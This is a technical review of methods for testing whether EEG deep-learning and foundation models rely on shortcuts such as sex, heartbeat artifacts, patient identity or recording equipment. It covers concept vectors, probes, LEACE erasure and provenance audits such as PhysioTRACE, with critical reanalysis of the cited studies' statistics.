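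The ECG result is puzzling if the networks were using the heart's signal. Other researchers have detected sex from 12-channel ECGs with deep learning, so that signal does carry information about sex. Jochmann and colleagues suggest that the difference arises as the signal travels from the heart to the scalp, which a single ECG channel can't capture. The networks may instead have used the size of the heartbeat relative to the brain's signals. The networks' kernels were also only 76 milliseconds long, too short to cover a whole heartbeat.

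### Retraining and altering the input of a fixed model

Jochmann and colleagues applied every alteration to both the training and the test data, so each row of the table describes new networks. It shows how much information about sex such a network can extract from the altered data. It doesn't show how much the original networks relied on what was removed.

Suppose a network could detect sex with 75% accuracy from either the heartbeat or the distribution of voltage over the scalp, and one trained network uses only the heartbeat. Removing the heartbeat from the recordings, without retraining the network, lowers its accuracy to 50%. A new network trained on the altered recordings learns the scalp distribution and reaches 75%. Someone who only retrained would conclude that the heartbeat hardly matters, although the first network depended on it completely.

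Doing both experiments gives a clearer answer:

| Fixed model, altered input | Model retrained on altered data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The model used the cue, and nothing else replaces it |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | The model used the cue although other information was available, or the alteration itself disrupted it |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The model didn't need the cue |
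| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | The alteration made training harder |

Bindra and Panwar flattened the slope of the power spectrum in the input without retraining the models. In a sleep dataset, a small convolutional network called EEGNet separated wakefulness from sleep with a balanced accuracy of 0.939, which fell to 0.502 on flattened recordings. The sham version of the alteration had no effect. Flattening also barely affected the same kind of network when it separated sleep stages N2 and N3, so the method doesn't simply ruin the signal. In a separate test with simpler models that received only power spectra, training on flattened spectra recovered some of the lost accuracy in some tasks, so the slope was not the only information available to those models.

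On Temple's abnormal corpus, flattening the slope lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 0.804 to 0.707. Bindra and Panwar stress this dependence on the slope, but when they kept the slope and instead removed the peaks that rhythms produce, balanced accuracy fell more, to 0.578. The network seems to have relied on the peaks at least as much as on the slope, unless recordings without peaks simply differed more from its training data.

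A drop in a fixed model's accuracy also doesn't show why the cue predicts the label. The abnormal recordings came from older patients on average, and the slope changes with age. Bindra and Panwar therefore paired abnormal and normal recordings from people of the same sex and within five years of age. After matching, flattening still lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy by 0.087, close to the 0.097 without matching. For a deeper network, the drop grew from 0.129 to 0.213. The slope evidently carries some information about abnormality beyond age and sex, although only 174 test patients remained after matching.

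For the sex detector, the missing experiment would go like this:

1. Train the network on raw EEG and leave its weights unchanged from then on.
2. Remove only the heart components from the test recordings and count how many predictions change.
3. As a sham, remove components of similar size that have nothing to do with the heart.
4. Add heart components from men to women's recordings, and the reverse, and count how often the prediction switches in the expected direction.

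Jochmann and colleagues rescaled every segment to the same standard deviation. If the analyst removes the heartbeat before this step, the rescaling slightly enlarges the rest of the signal, and the network may respond to that change. The scaling factor should therefore come from the unaltered segment.

### From detecting sex to a biased diagnosis

Jochmann and colleagues chose a tiny network, reasoning that if it could detect sex, larger diagnostic networks could too. Because several studies had stopped at about 80% accuracy, they suggested that this might be a limit. *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* (2024) later reported 90.7% on 356 test subjects. It lists earlier results of 81% from van Putten and colleagues, 83% from *Predicting Sex From EEG* (2020) and 87% from a third group.

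How much detecting sex could help a diagnostic model depends on the dataset. One public depression dataset has 46 people with depression, 34 of them women, and 75 healthy people, 40 of them women. Labeling every woman as depressed and every man as healthy would give a balanced accuracy of 60%. A network that detects sex correctly 80% of the time and uses nothing else would get 56%. This cue is weak, but combined with real signs of depression it could raise the overall score while causing more false alarms in women and more missed cases in men.

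A simple test is to calculate the AUROC separately for women and men, because a model can't separate women with depression from healthy women by detecting sex. If the AUROC is 0.80 for everyone together but 0.72 within each sex, sex or something correlated with it accounts for part of the higher figure. Error rates need the same breakdown, because the AUROC doesn't show whether the chosen threshold suits both sexes.

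Jochmann and colleagues also propose training one model on men and another on women, then comparing how well each detects the disease in people of one sex. Neither model can learn to use sex as a cue, since everyone in its training data has the same sex. If the model trained on men does much worse on women than the model trained on women, the signs of disease it learned probably differ between the sexes. For a fair comparison, the two training sets need to be the same size.

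A classifier can perform worse for one sex without using sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Kurbatskaya, Jaramillo-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing gender fairness in EEG-based machine learning detection of Parkinson's disease*, tested a simple classifier based on power in several frequency bands. It was 80.5% accurate in men and 63.7% in women, and it detected 88% of the men with Parkinson's disease but only 46% of the women with it. The share of women was nearly the same among patients (39 of 84) and controls (41 of 85), so being male was almost useless as a sign of disease in these data.

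The gap may be partly chance. The test set had only 32 men and 19 women, and the reported rates correspond to about 12 of 14 men and 5 of 11 women with the disease. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.08 for the difference. Kurbatskaya and colleagues also trained separate models on men and women to compare which features each selected. Of 203 features, the models selected 188 and 181, with 169 in common. The overlap is weak evidence about whether the signs of disease are the same in both sexes, because two random selections of those sizes would share about 168.

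The choice of fairness measure can also make a classifier look biased. Kwok, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data*, tested three networks on three depression datasets, including the 121-person dataset above. One of their measures, statistical parity, divides the share of people classified as depressed in the less common sex by the share in the other. They count values outside 0.80 to 1.20 as biased, and one network scored 0.54 on the 121-person dataset. But 26% of the men and 46% of the women in that dataset had depression, so a perfect classifier would score 0.56.

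A more relevant measure is the share of depressed people detected in one sex divided by the share detected in the other. This ratio was within the accepted range for all the networks before any correction for bias. That is reassuring only if the tests were sound. Some accuracies were above 98%, and Kwok and colleagues say that the datasets' owners supplied the splits, but not whether the training and test sets contained different people. If the same people were in both, the leakage could hide a difference between the sexes.

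### Later evidence from a non-clinical task

In *Exploring sex-related Biases in Deep Learning Models for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (March 2026), Zorzet, Peterson and colleagues looked for sex bias in networks that decode imagined hand movements, a task for brain-computer interfaces rather than diagnosis. Using two datasets with 106 people in total, they trained EEGNet on equal numbers of men and women and tested it on one excluded person at a time. Accuracy was 74–75% for women and 68–69% for men, but the differences were not statistically significant.

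Sex can't work as a shortcut here, because everyone imagined both left-hand and right-hand movements, so knowing a person's sex doesn't help tell the two apart. The same network performed near chance when the researchers trained it to detect sex from these data. They had kept only three electrodes, though, and sex may be easier to detect when electrodes cover more of the scalp.

Zorzet and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how distinct each person's left-hand and right-hand signals were, which they measured without using the network. In one dataset, this measure correlated with accuracy at 0.83. The explanation fits the other dataset less well. In its second session, women's signals were on average no more distinct than men's, yet the network was five points more accurate for women. In clinical models too, a lower score in one sex may come from the signals, the disease or the model,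 and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### When an artifact may be real evidence

An artifact can also carry information that a doctor would want a model to use. In *Diagnostic and prognostic EEG analysis of critically ill patients*, Jonas, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on five-minute recordings from 358 patients with impaired consciousness at four Swiss hospitals. They kept recordings with blinks, muscle activity and movement. The network predicted good outcomes with an AUROC of 0.703 and survival with an AUROC of 0.721.

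To see what the network used, they inspected the ten-second segments that it classified with at least 90% confidence and computed Grad-CAM maps for each outcome. Blinks appeared in 8 of the 68 recordings for which the network confidently and correctly predicted a good outcome, and the maps marked them as evidence for that outcome. This makes medical sense, since a patient who blinks is probably less deeply unconscious.

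The evidence about other artifacts is less consistent. Jonas and colleagues say in their discussion that movement was also associated with predictions of a good outcome, because a moving patient is usually in a lighter coma, but their results don't support this. Among the recordings where the network confidently predicted a bad outcome for patients who then did well, four had large movement artifacts and three had strong muscle artifacts. According to the maps, muscle activity usually counted towards a prediction of a bad outcome. If movement is a good sign, the network had learned to treat it as a bad one, at least for some patients.

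Jonas and colleagues didn't remove the blinks and rerun the fixed network, so we don't know how much blinks affected its predictions. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the cue is safe to use, because sedated patients blink less and blinks may partly indicate who received less sedation. The reference electrode was also near Fpz on the forehead at some hospitals and near Cz at the top of the head at others. A forehead reference picks up blinks and spreads them to every channel, so the same blink could produce a quite different signal at another hospital. Checking this would require comparing the effect of removing blinks at each hospital, among patients with similar sedation.

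## Finding what a model's internal representation contains and uses

Altering the signal works only for a cue that an analyst can isolate in the recording. Analysts can't filter a patient's age or identity out of an EEG, because both affect the whole signal. It may be easier to find and remove them inside the network. LaBraM, for example, turns five seconds of EEG into 200 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 200-dimensional space. If older people's recordings tend to lie in one part of that space and younger people's in another, the representation contains information about age.

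Researchers mainly use three tools to study a model's internal representation. Concept activation vectors show whether the output changes when the representation moves towards a concept, such as epileptic spikes. Probes measure how accurately a simple model can predict a property from the representation. Erasure removes the property so researchers can check what else changes.

### Concept activation vectors

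Suppose the model labels recordings normal or abnormal, and the concept is "epileptic spikes". The method, known as TCAV, works like this:

1. Collect recordings that contain spikes, and a set of random recordings.
2. Run them all through the network up to a chosen layer and save the representations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the spikes, is the concept activation vector v.
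4. For each abnormal test recording x, compute how fast the "abnormal" score rises as the representation moves along v. This is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the representation and h is the rest of the network.
5. Report the share of those test recordings for which S(x) is above zero.

A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the output for almost every recording, a score near 0 means that it lowers the output for almost every recording, and a score of 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The score doesn't depend on the size of S(x), so a concept that raises the output by a tiny amount for every recording also scores 1.

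Like the classifier weights that Haufe and colleagues examined, the vector may include numbers that only cancel noise and don't represent the concept. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes two alternatives. One is the difference between the two groups' average representations, and the other is the direction that best correlates with the strength of the concept.

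### Concepts in an abnormality detector

Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, applied TCAV to a convolutional network that was 85.1% accurate on Temple's abnormal corpus. They took their concepts from labelled events, frequency bands, and the age and sex in the file headers. They also had an epileptologist label EEGs from 45 patients at the university hospital in Aachen to check that the event results didn't depend on Temple's recordings. They tested the network's last four layers and averaged each score over 100 random selections of examples.

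| Concept | Scores for "abnormal" |
|---|---|
| Spikes, and two kinds of periodic discharge (Temple) | Significant in all four layers |
| Spikes (Aachen) | Consistently high |
| Eye movements, other artifacts, background (Temple) | Not significant in the earlier layers, a few high scores in the later ones |
| Theta and delta | Significant with both filtered EEG and artificial waves |
| Male, female | No significant effect across the layers |
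| Aged 60 or over | Significant in the earlier layers |
| Aged 30 or under | High in the last layer only |

The results for discharges are the most convincing because they held up in a second version of the test, which compares concepts with one another instead of with random recordings. In that version, delta lost its significance, while alpha, beta and gamma gained high scores in some layers. Eye movements became significant in three of the four layers in the Aachen recordings, so this network may respond to them after all.

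The result for sex is only weak evidence that the network ignores sex. Each classifier learned from only 50 examples of its concept, while the first layer tested holds 384 × 50 = 19,200 numbers for each recording. The classifiers for sex and age did little better than guessing, so their vectors may not represent those concepts. The recordings contain information about sex, since Jochmann and colleagues' tiny network detected it in the same corpus.

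Brenner and colleagues suggest that the scores for age may reflect the slightly larger number of older people in the training set. Bindra and Panwar found that older people are more common among the abnormal recordings, which would explain the scores more directly. The scores could come from a network that used age as a shortcut or from an unreliable vector.

An earlier study, *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, 2023), tested the foundation model BENDR using concepts formed from labelled EEG datasets and from anatomy. An anatomical concept is activity in one frequency band in one region of the brain. According to Brenner and colleagues, the model was sensitive to epileptic discharges when it classified seizures, and its sensitivities for left-fist movements matched how functions are known to be divided between the brain's two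 hemispheres. They also criticise the study for using 60-second windows as examples of events that are often much shorter, because one window can then contain several kinds of event.

### Why concept scores vary

A user can get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would change the conclusion from a positive influence to none. The score varies because different random recordings in the comparison set give a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text and tabular data are consistent with this, but they did not test EEG.

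The score itself may stay unstable even with a very large N, because it only counts the inputs for which S(x) is positive. If the true value for some input is zero, even a tiny remaining error in the vector decides whether that input counts. Averaging the score over several runs makes its variance inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Averaging removes only the randomness that comes from the comparison set. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that a concept can have different directions in different layers, and that two sets of examples of the same concept can give quite different vectors. A vector for "spikes" may therefore partly reflect how one hospital records them, so the second set of examples from Aachen is a valuable check.

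### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a frozen representation. For a numerical property such as alpha power, its prediction is w · h + b, where h is the representation and the weights w and constant b are learned in training. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the property's variance that the probe explains in held-out recordings. A useful control is to shuffle the property's values between recordings and retrain the probe, because a probe with 200 inputs can find patterns by chance.

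A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the property it detects. Suppose a representation contains age as one of its numbers, and the diagnostic classifier on top gives that number a weight of zero. A probe can read age perfectly, although that number never affects the diagnosis.

In the Identity Trap audit, Lin and colleagues trained a probe to identify which person each EEG segment came from. They divided each person's data into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Depending on the dataset, the probe identified the right person for 67–93% of segments with LaBraM and CBraMod and for 93–99% with REVE. Chance accuracy was at most about 7%.

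The probe may partly be recognizing the recording rather than the person. In the dementia dataset, each person has only one recording, so the probe can't distinguish a personal trait from how the cap sat that day. Lin and colleagues regard the datasets with several recordings per person as a test of stability across sessions. But where people have two recordings each, every test block comes at least partly from a recording that also supplied training data. A stricter test would train on one session and test on another.

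### Erasing a property

Linear erasure moves the points in a model's representation so that two groups, such as men and women, have the same centre. Before erasure, a linear classifier can separate the groups because their centres differ. Afterwards, it can do no better than predict the overall proportions of men and women for every point.

Many edits would achieve this, including setting all the numbers to zero. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest change on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the edit as

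r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (x − μ),

where μ is the average representation and Σ its covariance matrix. The formula reads from right to left. LEACE centres the point, rescales the space so that the points spread equally in all directions, picks out the part P that is related to the property, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result. A property with two values, such as sex, takes up at most one direction, and one with k values takes up at most k − 1.

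The heartbeat example shows what the rescaling achieves. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, and the analyst wants to erase s. LEACE computes x₁ − x₂ = s and subtracts it from x₁, which leaves (n, n). A cruder eraser without the rescaling sets x₁ to zero because only x₁ is correlated with s, which leaves (0, n). Both results are free of s, but the cruder eraser has also removed n from the first number. If the network relied on that n, its accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to s.

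LEACE removes only information that a linear classifier can use. If one group forms a ball and the other a ring around it, they have the same centre, so LEACE changes nothing, but a small neural network can still separate them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that equal centres don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0, while 90% of the other group score 1 and 10% score −9, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.90.

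### The aperiodic background

The smooth slope on which brain rhythms appear as peaks is the aperiodic background, also known as the 1/f background. It differs between people and is fairly stable within each person, so it is a candidate for what makes an EEG recognisable. A standard model of the power spectrum P(f) is

log₁₀ P(f) = b − χ log₁₀ f + peaks,

where b sets the height of the background and χ its steepness. With χ = 2, the background power at 20 Hz is a hundredth of that at 2 Hz.

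To remove the background, Lin and colleagues did the following for each channel:

1. Fit b, χ and the peaks to the power spectrum.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the recording.
3. Divide the size of each coefficient by the square root of the fitted background power at that frequency, and leave its phase unchanged.
4. Transform back to a signal over time.

The new signal has a flat background, with the peaks still standing out. But the division removes b as well as the slope, so it removes differences in overall amplitude between channels and between people. These differences depend partly on the skull, the electrode contact and the reference. An effect of this procedure is therefore not necessarily due to removing the slope.

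To remove the peaks instead, they subtracted the fitted peak power from the squared size of each coefficient and set negative results to zero. This probably leaves much of each peak, because power varies widely from one frequency to the next within a single recording, and subtracting an average only partly reduces the highest values. For a noise-like rhythm whose peak is ten times as high as the background, about 41% of the power would remain, whereas removing the peak completely would leave 10%.

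### The Identity Trap audit

Lin and colleagues applied five tests to LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. They measured how much the representations vary between people, erased identity with LEACE, removed the aperiodic background, probed each network at several depths, and checked whether different people's representations shift in the same direction when their state changes. The four datasets were all small:

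| What the labels distinguish | People / recordings | Does the label vary within a person? | Identity share, frozen | Identity share, fine-tuned | Effect of erasing identity on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 / 72 | Yes | 27–30% | 45–60% | +6.0 to +12.0 points |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 / 72 | Yes | 31–39% | 49–51% | +0.9 to +7.4 points |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 / 65 | No | 46–59% | 79–82% | Undefined |
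| High or low chronic stress | 17 / 70 | For 3 of 17 people | 18–21% | 53–81% | Undefined |

The identity share is the percentage of the representation's total variance that comes from differences between people's averages. It would be 0% if everyone had the same average and 100% if each person's segments all had the same representation. For the chronic-stress data, it covers only the 14 people with a constant label.

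These shares were 13 to 89 times as large as in random numbers, but the multiples depend strongly on the amount of data. With S people and N segments, random numbers give a share of about (S − 1)/(N − 1). This is 2.05% for the arithmetic data and 0.29% for the stress data, which have far more segments per person. LaBraM's identity share is therefore 13 times the random share on the arithmetic data and 71 times on the stress data, even though the share itself is larger on the arithmetic data (27% against 21%). Random numbers are also a weak baseline, because segments from one person resemble each other in any slowly changing signal. An untrained network or a set of hand-made features would be a better baseline.

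LEACE reduced the linear identity probe's accuracy to chance or below on every dataset. But it left much of the identity information in REVE's representations, since a small neural network could still use them to identify 56% of the people in the sleep-deprivation data and 40% in the stress data. With the erased representations of LaBraM or CBraMod, the network identified no more than 7%.

### Does erasing identity improve the model?

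On the arithmetic data, erasing identity raised LaBraM's balanced accuracy by 12.0 points, to 0.875, slightly above the 0.847 of a classifier using hand-made features. With only 72 recordings, 12 points corresponds to about nine recordings. Lin and colleagues also found gains of 4.2 to 26.7 points on three more datasets with well-established EEG markers. On two datasets without such markers, the change in accuracy ranged from −18.4 to +4.6 points.

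The increase is consistent where a marker exists, but the reported p-value of 0.00024 overstates the evidence. It was calculated as if the 12 increases were independent, although they come from three models tested on the same four datasets. Counting each dataset once gives four increases out of four, with p = 0.06.

A clinic may also not see this gain. After erasure, the linear identity probe scored 0.0% on the arithmetic data, well below the 2.8% expected from guessing, probably because the eraser had been fitted to the test segments as well as the training segments. If so, erasure gave every person, including those in the test set, the same average over both states. A person's arithmetic and rest recordings then lie on opposite sides of that average, which makes them easier to tell apart. A new patient with a single recording in an unknown state wouldn't have this advantage.

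Removing the aperiodic background lowered the identity probe's accuracy by 9 to 19 points on LaBraM and CBraMod. On the arithmetic data, for example, its accuracy on LaBraM fell from 88% to 69%, so most of the information about identity must lie outside the aperiodic background. On REVE, the drop was at most 1.2 points. Lin and colleagues call their finding a correlation, not a mechanism.

Removing the peaks changed almost nothing, even for Alzheimer's disease, where the accepted marker is a slower and weaker alpha peak. Either the models use something else to separate patients from controls, or the procedure left enough of the peak for a retrained probe to use.

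Tests at different depths showed that identity becomes readable within the first two or three blocks of layers. Alzheimer's disease was also most readable early on, at a balanced accuracy of 0.78 to 0.83, and slightly less readable in the final layers. When people began mental arithmetic, the representations of their EEG shifted in only weakly similar directions, with an average cosine between two people's shifts of 0.07 to 0.15, where 1 would mean the same direction. For sleep deprivation the average cosine was about 0, so a classifier that works within one person would be unlikely to work on another.

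### Frozen and fine-tuned models

Lin and colleagues' results table shows that fine-tuning changed balanced accuracy by no more than one point in three of 12 comparisons, not in 10 as they write. Fine-tuning lowered balanced accuracy in nine comparisons, by up to 6.1 points, and raised it in the other three, by up to 3.4. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Their broader conclusion that fine-tuning rarely helps still fits the table.

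Fine-tuning increased the identity share in all 12 cases, by 10 to 63 points. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the two datasets with an established marker, and changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points in the other two. These ranges overlap slightly, although the preprint describes them as not overlapping. With only two datasets of each kind, the pattern is a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

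Cross-validation may have inflated the fine-tuned identity shares. It produces five fine-tuned networks, each tested on different people. Lin and colleagues pooled the test representations from all five for a later analysis. If they did the same here, differences between the networks would count as differences between people.

### Why erasure cannot test a fixed diagnosis

Suppose two patients have averages of 6 and 8 on one axis of the representation, and two controls have averages of 2 and 4. Erasing identity gives all four people the same average, 5. Both groups then average 5 as well, so no linear classifier can predict the diagnosis. This happens whether the difference between the groups came from Alzheimer's disease or from personal traits that happened to be more common among the patients.

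If a person always has the same label, their diagnosis is part of what distinguishes them from others, so the eraser can't remove their identity without also removing their diagnosis. Accuracy would therefore be certain to fall, and the fall would be uninformative. This is a serious limit because most clinical datasets give each person one diagnosis. It also applies to most of the chronic-stress data.

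Some conditions change within a person. For example, researchers can record someone during and after a depressive episode, although treatment usually changes at the same time. Lin and colleagues argue that no recording protocol can separate dementia from a person's identity, and that researchers must instead show that the model's features correspond to an independently established marker.

Testing on many more people would also help, since a trait that happens to be common among 36 patients is unlikely to be equally common among the next 500. It wouldn't help with confounders such as age or medication.

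### An audit of 63 hand-made features

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, a May 2026 preprint, combines probes and erasure. It examines 63 established EEG features, including band power, signal irregularity and the correlation between channels, across three models (CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM) and five tasks, for a total of 945 cases.

The tasks cover depression, sleep stages, two problems involving seizures, and one that the preprint labels "Stress", which is distinguishing mental arithmetic from rest. The "Stress" task has 1,707 segments, the same number as Lin and colleagues' arithmetic data, so the two audits almost certainly used the same recordings. The task is unrelated to their chronic-stress data.

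For each case, the researchers probed all 12 blocks of the network and found the block where the feature was most readable. They counted the feature as encoded if the probe's R² was at least 0.04 and clearly above that of control probes, and if it met some minor conditions. In total, 847 cases (89.6%) qualified. An R² of 0.04 is a low threshold, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.2, but frequency features typically had an R² between 0.7 and 0.85.

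They then erased the feature at that block, ran the rest of the fixed network, and measured how much its task performance fell. They counted a feature as used if the fall was statistically significant and larger than after erasing random directions. This was true of 648 cases (68.6%). In another 199 (21.1%), the feature was readable but erasing it had no confirmed effect. The researchers conclude that a claim based only on probes needs to be tested with an intervention before it is treated as evidence that a model relies on a feature. Their results support this advice, but the 68.6% figure is less certain.

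### Correlated features and the simplified eraser

Many of the 63 features measure nearly the same thing. They include the signal's variance, standard deviation and root mean square, and the last two are identical when the average voltage is zero. The logarithm of the theta–beta ratio is log theta power minus log beta power.

Erasing one feature also erases part of any feature correlated with it. Suppose the network uses only feature A, and feature B has a correlation of 0.8 with A. Erasing everything linearly related to B removes up to 0.8² = 64% of the variance of A. The network's accuracy falls, so B counts as used even though the network never used it.

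The preprint checks for this by grouping features with correlations above 0.8 within each family, keeping only the feature with the largest effect from each group, and comparing the family's average effect before and after. The averages hardly changed, but removing near-copies with similar effects wouldn't change an average much. The check also ignores correlations between families and leaves the count of 648 unchanged. A better test would erase only the part of B that A doesn't predict.

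The eraser is the cruder one from the heartbeat example, which omits the rescaling. The preprint acknowledges this and presents its results as evidence about an approximation to LEACE. When the numbers in a representation are strongly correlated, this eraser can remove much more than the target feature.

The comparison with random directions doesn't fully control for such damage. Most of the features correspond to six columns, so their random control removes six of the 200 directions, which contain about 3% of the variance on average. The directions related to band power may contain far more of the variance. Shuffling the feature between recordings would be a fairer control, because chance correlations tend to appear in the directions where the representation varies most. The researchers computed this control but didn't require a feature to pass it.

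Some of the results look like general damage to the network. For LaBraM's seizure detection, all 63 features counted as used. On the Temple slowing corpus, erasing the most influential features lowered LaBraM's score from 0.700 to about 0.171. A model that gave the same answer for every segment would score about 0.17 on a task with three equally common classes, so the erasures may have stopped the network from working at all.

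The significance tests also produce too many false positives because they treat segments from one person as independent. The 68.6% could be too low, since a linear eraser in the middle of a network may leave nonlinear traces that later layers can use, but it is probably too high because of correlated features and excess damage.

### How much of the advantage the features recover

The last step asks whether the features counted as used can replace the foundation model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on them and computed the closure ratio:

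closure = (score of the features − score of random numbers) / (score of the foundation model − score of random numbers).

The average was 79.3%. Because random numbers perform at about chance level, this is the share of the foundation model's above-chance performance that the features achieved. It doesn't measure how much of the model's gain over older methods they explain.

The preprint also gives scores for a much simpler classifier that received only the power in five frequency bands. Putting those scores into the same formula gives a higher average:

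| Task | Features counted as used | Power in five bands |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 99% | 98% |
| Sleep stages | 94% | 80% |
| Seizure detection (Siena) | 81% | 91% |
| Temple slowing corpus | 66% | 83% |
| Mental arithmetic | 56% | 57% |
| Average | 79% | 82% |

Only sleep staging shows a clear benefit from the larger set. On both seizure-related tasks, band power did better for all three foundation models. The slowing corpus had only 109 training segments, while the features counted as used supplied more than 200 columns, so the larger classifier probably overfitted. Overfitting explains at least part of the missing 34% on the slowing task, which the preprint interprets as a sign of signal structures that researchers have not yet named, or of nonlinear combinations.

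The preprint also reports that replacing the used features with the same number of randomly selected features lowered the closure ratio in every case. This would be good evidence that the audit had picked out the right features, but the claim can't be true for LaBraM's seizure detection, where all 63 features counted as used and a random selection of 63 is therefore the same set.

A logistic regression can also match a network's score while making different errors, so even a closure ratio of 99% doesn't show that they work the same way. On the depression data, band power alone reached an AUROC of 0.981, which is surprisingly high for an illness that models detected with a balanced accuracy of only 67% in 485 people. The features may capture depression, medication or a difference in how the two groups were recorded, and the closure ratio would be the same in each case.

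## Testing whether a diagnosis depends on how the EEG was recorded

Two common findings are not enough to show that a model relies on recording equipment: that a probe can identify the equipment from the model's representation, and that accuracy falls at a new hospital. Zare could identify a recording's dataset from the representations of any of five foundation models, but a diagnostic classifier built on those representations might not use that information. Accuracy can fall at a new hospital because its patients are less ill or have other diseases. It can also stay high even if the model relies on equipment, provided that equipment and diagnosis are correlated in the same way there.

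The PhysioTRACE audit (Mussabayeva et al., September 2026) tests more directly whether a model relies on the recording equipment. It changes which equipment goes with which diagnosis in the test data, while keeping the recordings and the model the same.

### Readable and relied upon

Studies of image and language models have found the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes could read the number of objects from parts of an image network's last layer that no longer affected its answer. In a middle layer, the researchers could change the answer by swapping in values from another image, although probes could read little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar test on a language model, using a probe for whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered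 to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Mussabayeva and colleagues compared models on several datasets and concluded that how easily a recording's origin can be read from a model doesn't predict whether the model will do badly elsewhere, because the relationship changes sign from one dataset to the next. In their heart (ECG) data, for example, the network with the least information about the recording site also did worst at other sites. But that network was poor everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.720 at the site where its classifier was trained and 0.706 at the others. How much performance a model loses at new sites is a better measure of its robustness than how well it performs there.

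The choice of measure matters in their sleep data too. They gave three EEG foundation models the same 30-second segments under four references, and measured the balanced accuracy of sleep staging:

| Model | Reference correctly identified (chance 25%) | Staging, same reference | Staging, different reference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 33.5% | 0.456 | 0.439 | 0.017 |
| BIOT | 38.8% | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.031 |
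| CBraMod | 54.4% | 0.487 | 0.410 | 0.077 |

Models with more readable provenance lose more accuracy under a different reference, although three models would line up this way by chance one time in six. Their accuracy under that reference doesn't follow readability, since BIOT does best. Models with more readable provenance also mostly lost more in the ECG data and in a dataset of brain responses during spelling tasks. The spelling data are weak evidence, because all 15,312 test trials came from four people. Readable provenance may therefore be a reasonable warning sign for such losses.

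Altering the recordings comes closer to testing whether a detector relies on how the EEG was recorded. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) presents software that runs a fixed seizure detector on altered copies of the same recordings, for instance with a narrower filter or after resampling to a lower rate and back. This measures how well the detector handles different equipment, but accuracy can fall for reasons other than a shortcut. Resampling to 50 readings a second removes everything above 25 Hz, so a detector that legitimately uses faster seizure activity would do worse. As Mohammadi and Zarei describe it, the reference test subtracts the average of all channels. This may do nothing to most of the recordings, which they had already referenced to that average.

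### How the audit works

PhysioTRACE takes a frozen network and examines the small classifier on top, which Mussabayeva and colleagues call the head. It goes like this:

1. Train a probe to identify the provenance, such as the device, and measure how well it does on test recordings.
2. Train two heads on the same representations. The exposed head learns from data in which provenance goes with diagnosis. For the control head, weight the training data so that the two are independent. Leave both heads unchanged from then on.
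3. Test both heads on the same recordings, weighted first so that the association matches the exposed head's training data, and then so that it is reversed.
4. If the exposed head loses clearly more than the control head, use the training data to find the directions in the representation that carry the provenance. Remove them and repeat step 3.
5. Remove the same number of random directions for comparison, and check that ordinary accuracy hasn't fallen by more than a preset limit.

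The score in step 1 does not affect the verdict. It is the average of log₂(q/q₀), where q is the probability the probe assigns to the true source and q₀ is that source's share of the training data. With three equally common references, a probe that always assigns the true one a probability of 80% scores log₂(0.8 / 0.333) = 1.26 bits, and a perfect probe scores 1.58 bits.

The two-site example shows how step 3 works. Its test set had 80 patients and 20 controls from site A, and 20 patients and 80 controls from site B. To reverse the association between site and diagnosis, the analyst gives each patient from site A a weight of 20/80 = 0.25 and each control from site A a weight of 80/20 = 4. For site B, each patient gets 4 and each control 0.25. The weighted test set still has 100 patients and 100 controls, and each site still contributes half of the combined total. But the rule "site A means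 patient" is now right only 20% of the time. The weighting also makes the results less precise, because 200 recordings with these weights carry about as much information as 62 with equal weights.

The result of step 3 is the excess vulnerability, G:

G = (exposed head's AUROC as trained − reversed) − (control head's AUROC as trained − reversed).

"As trained" means that the test data have the same association as the exposed head's training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exposed head falls from 0.88 to 0.66 and the control head from 0.80 to 0.79. Then

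G = (0.88 − 0.66) − (0.80 − 0.79) = 0.21.

The control head can lose accuracy because the weights change which patients count most. If site A's patients are easier to recognise than site B's, any head will do worse once site B's patients carry most of the weight. Subtracting the control head's drop in accuracy leaves only the extra drop caused by training under the association. But if the control head also uses the equipment, G excludes the accuracy it loses by doing so.

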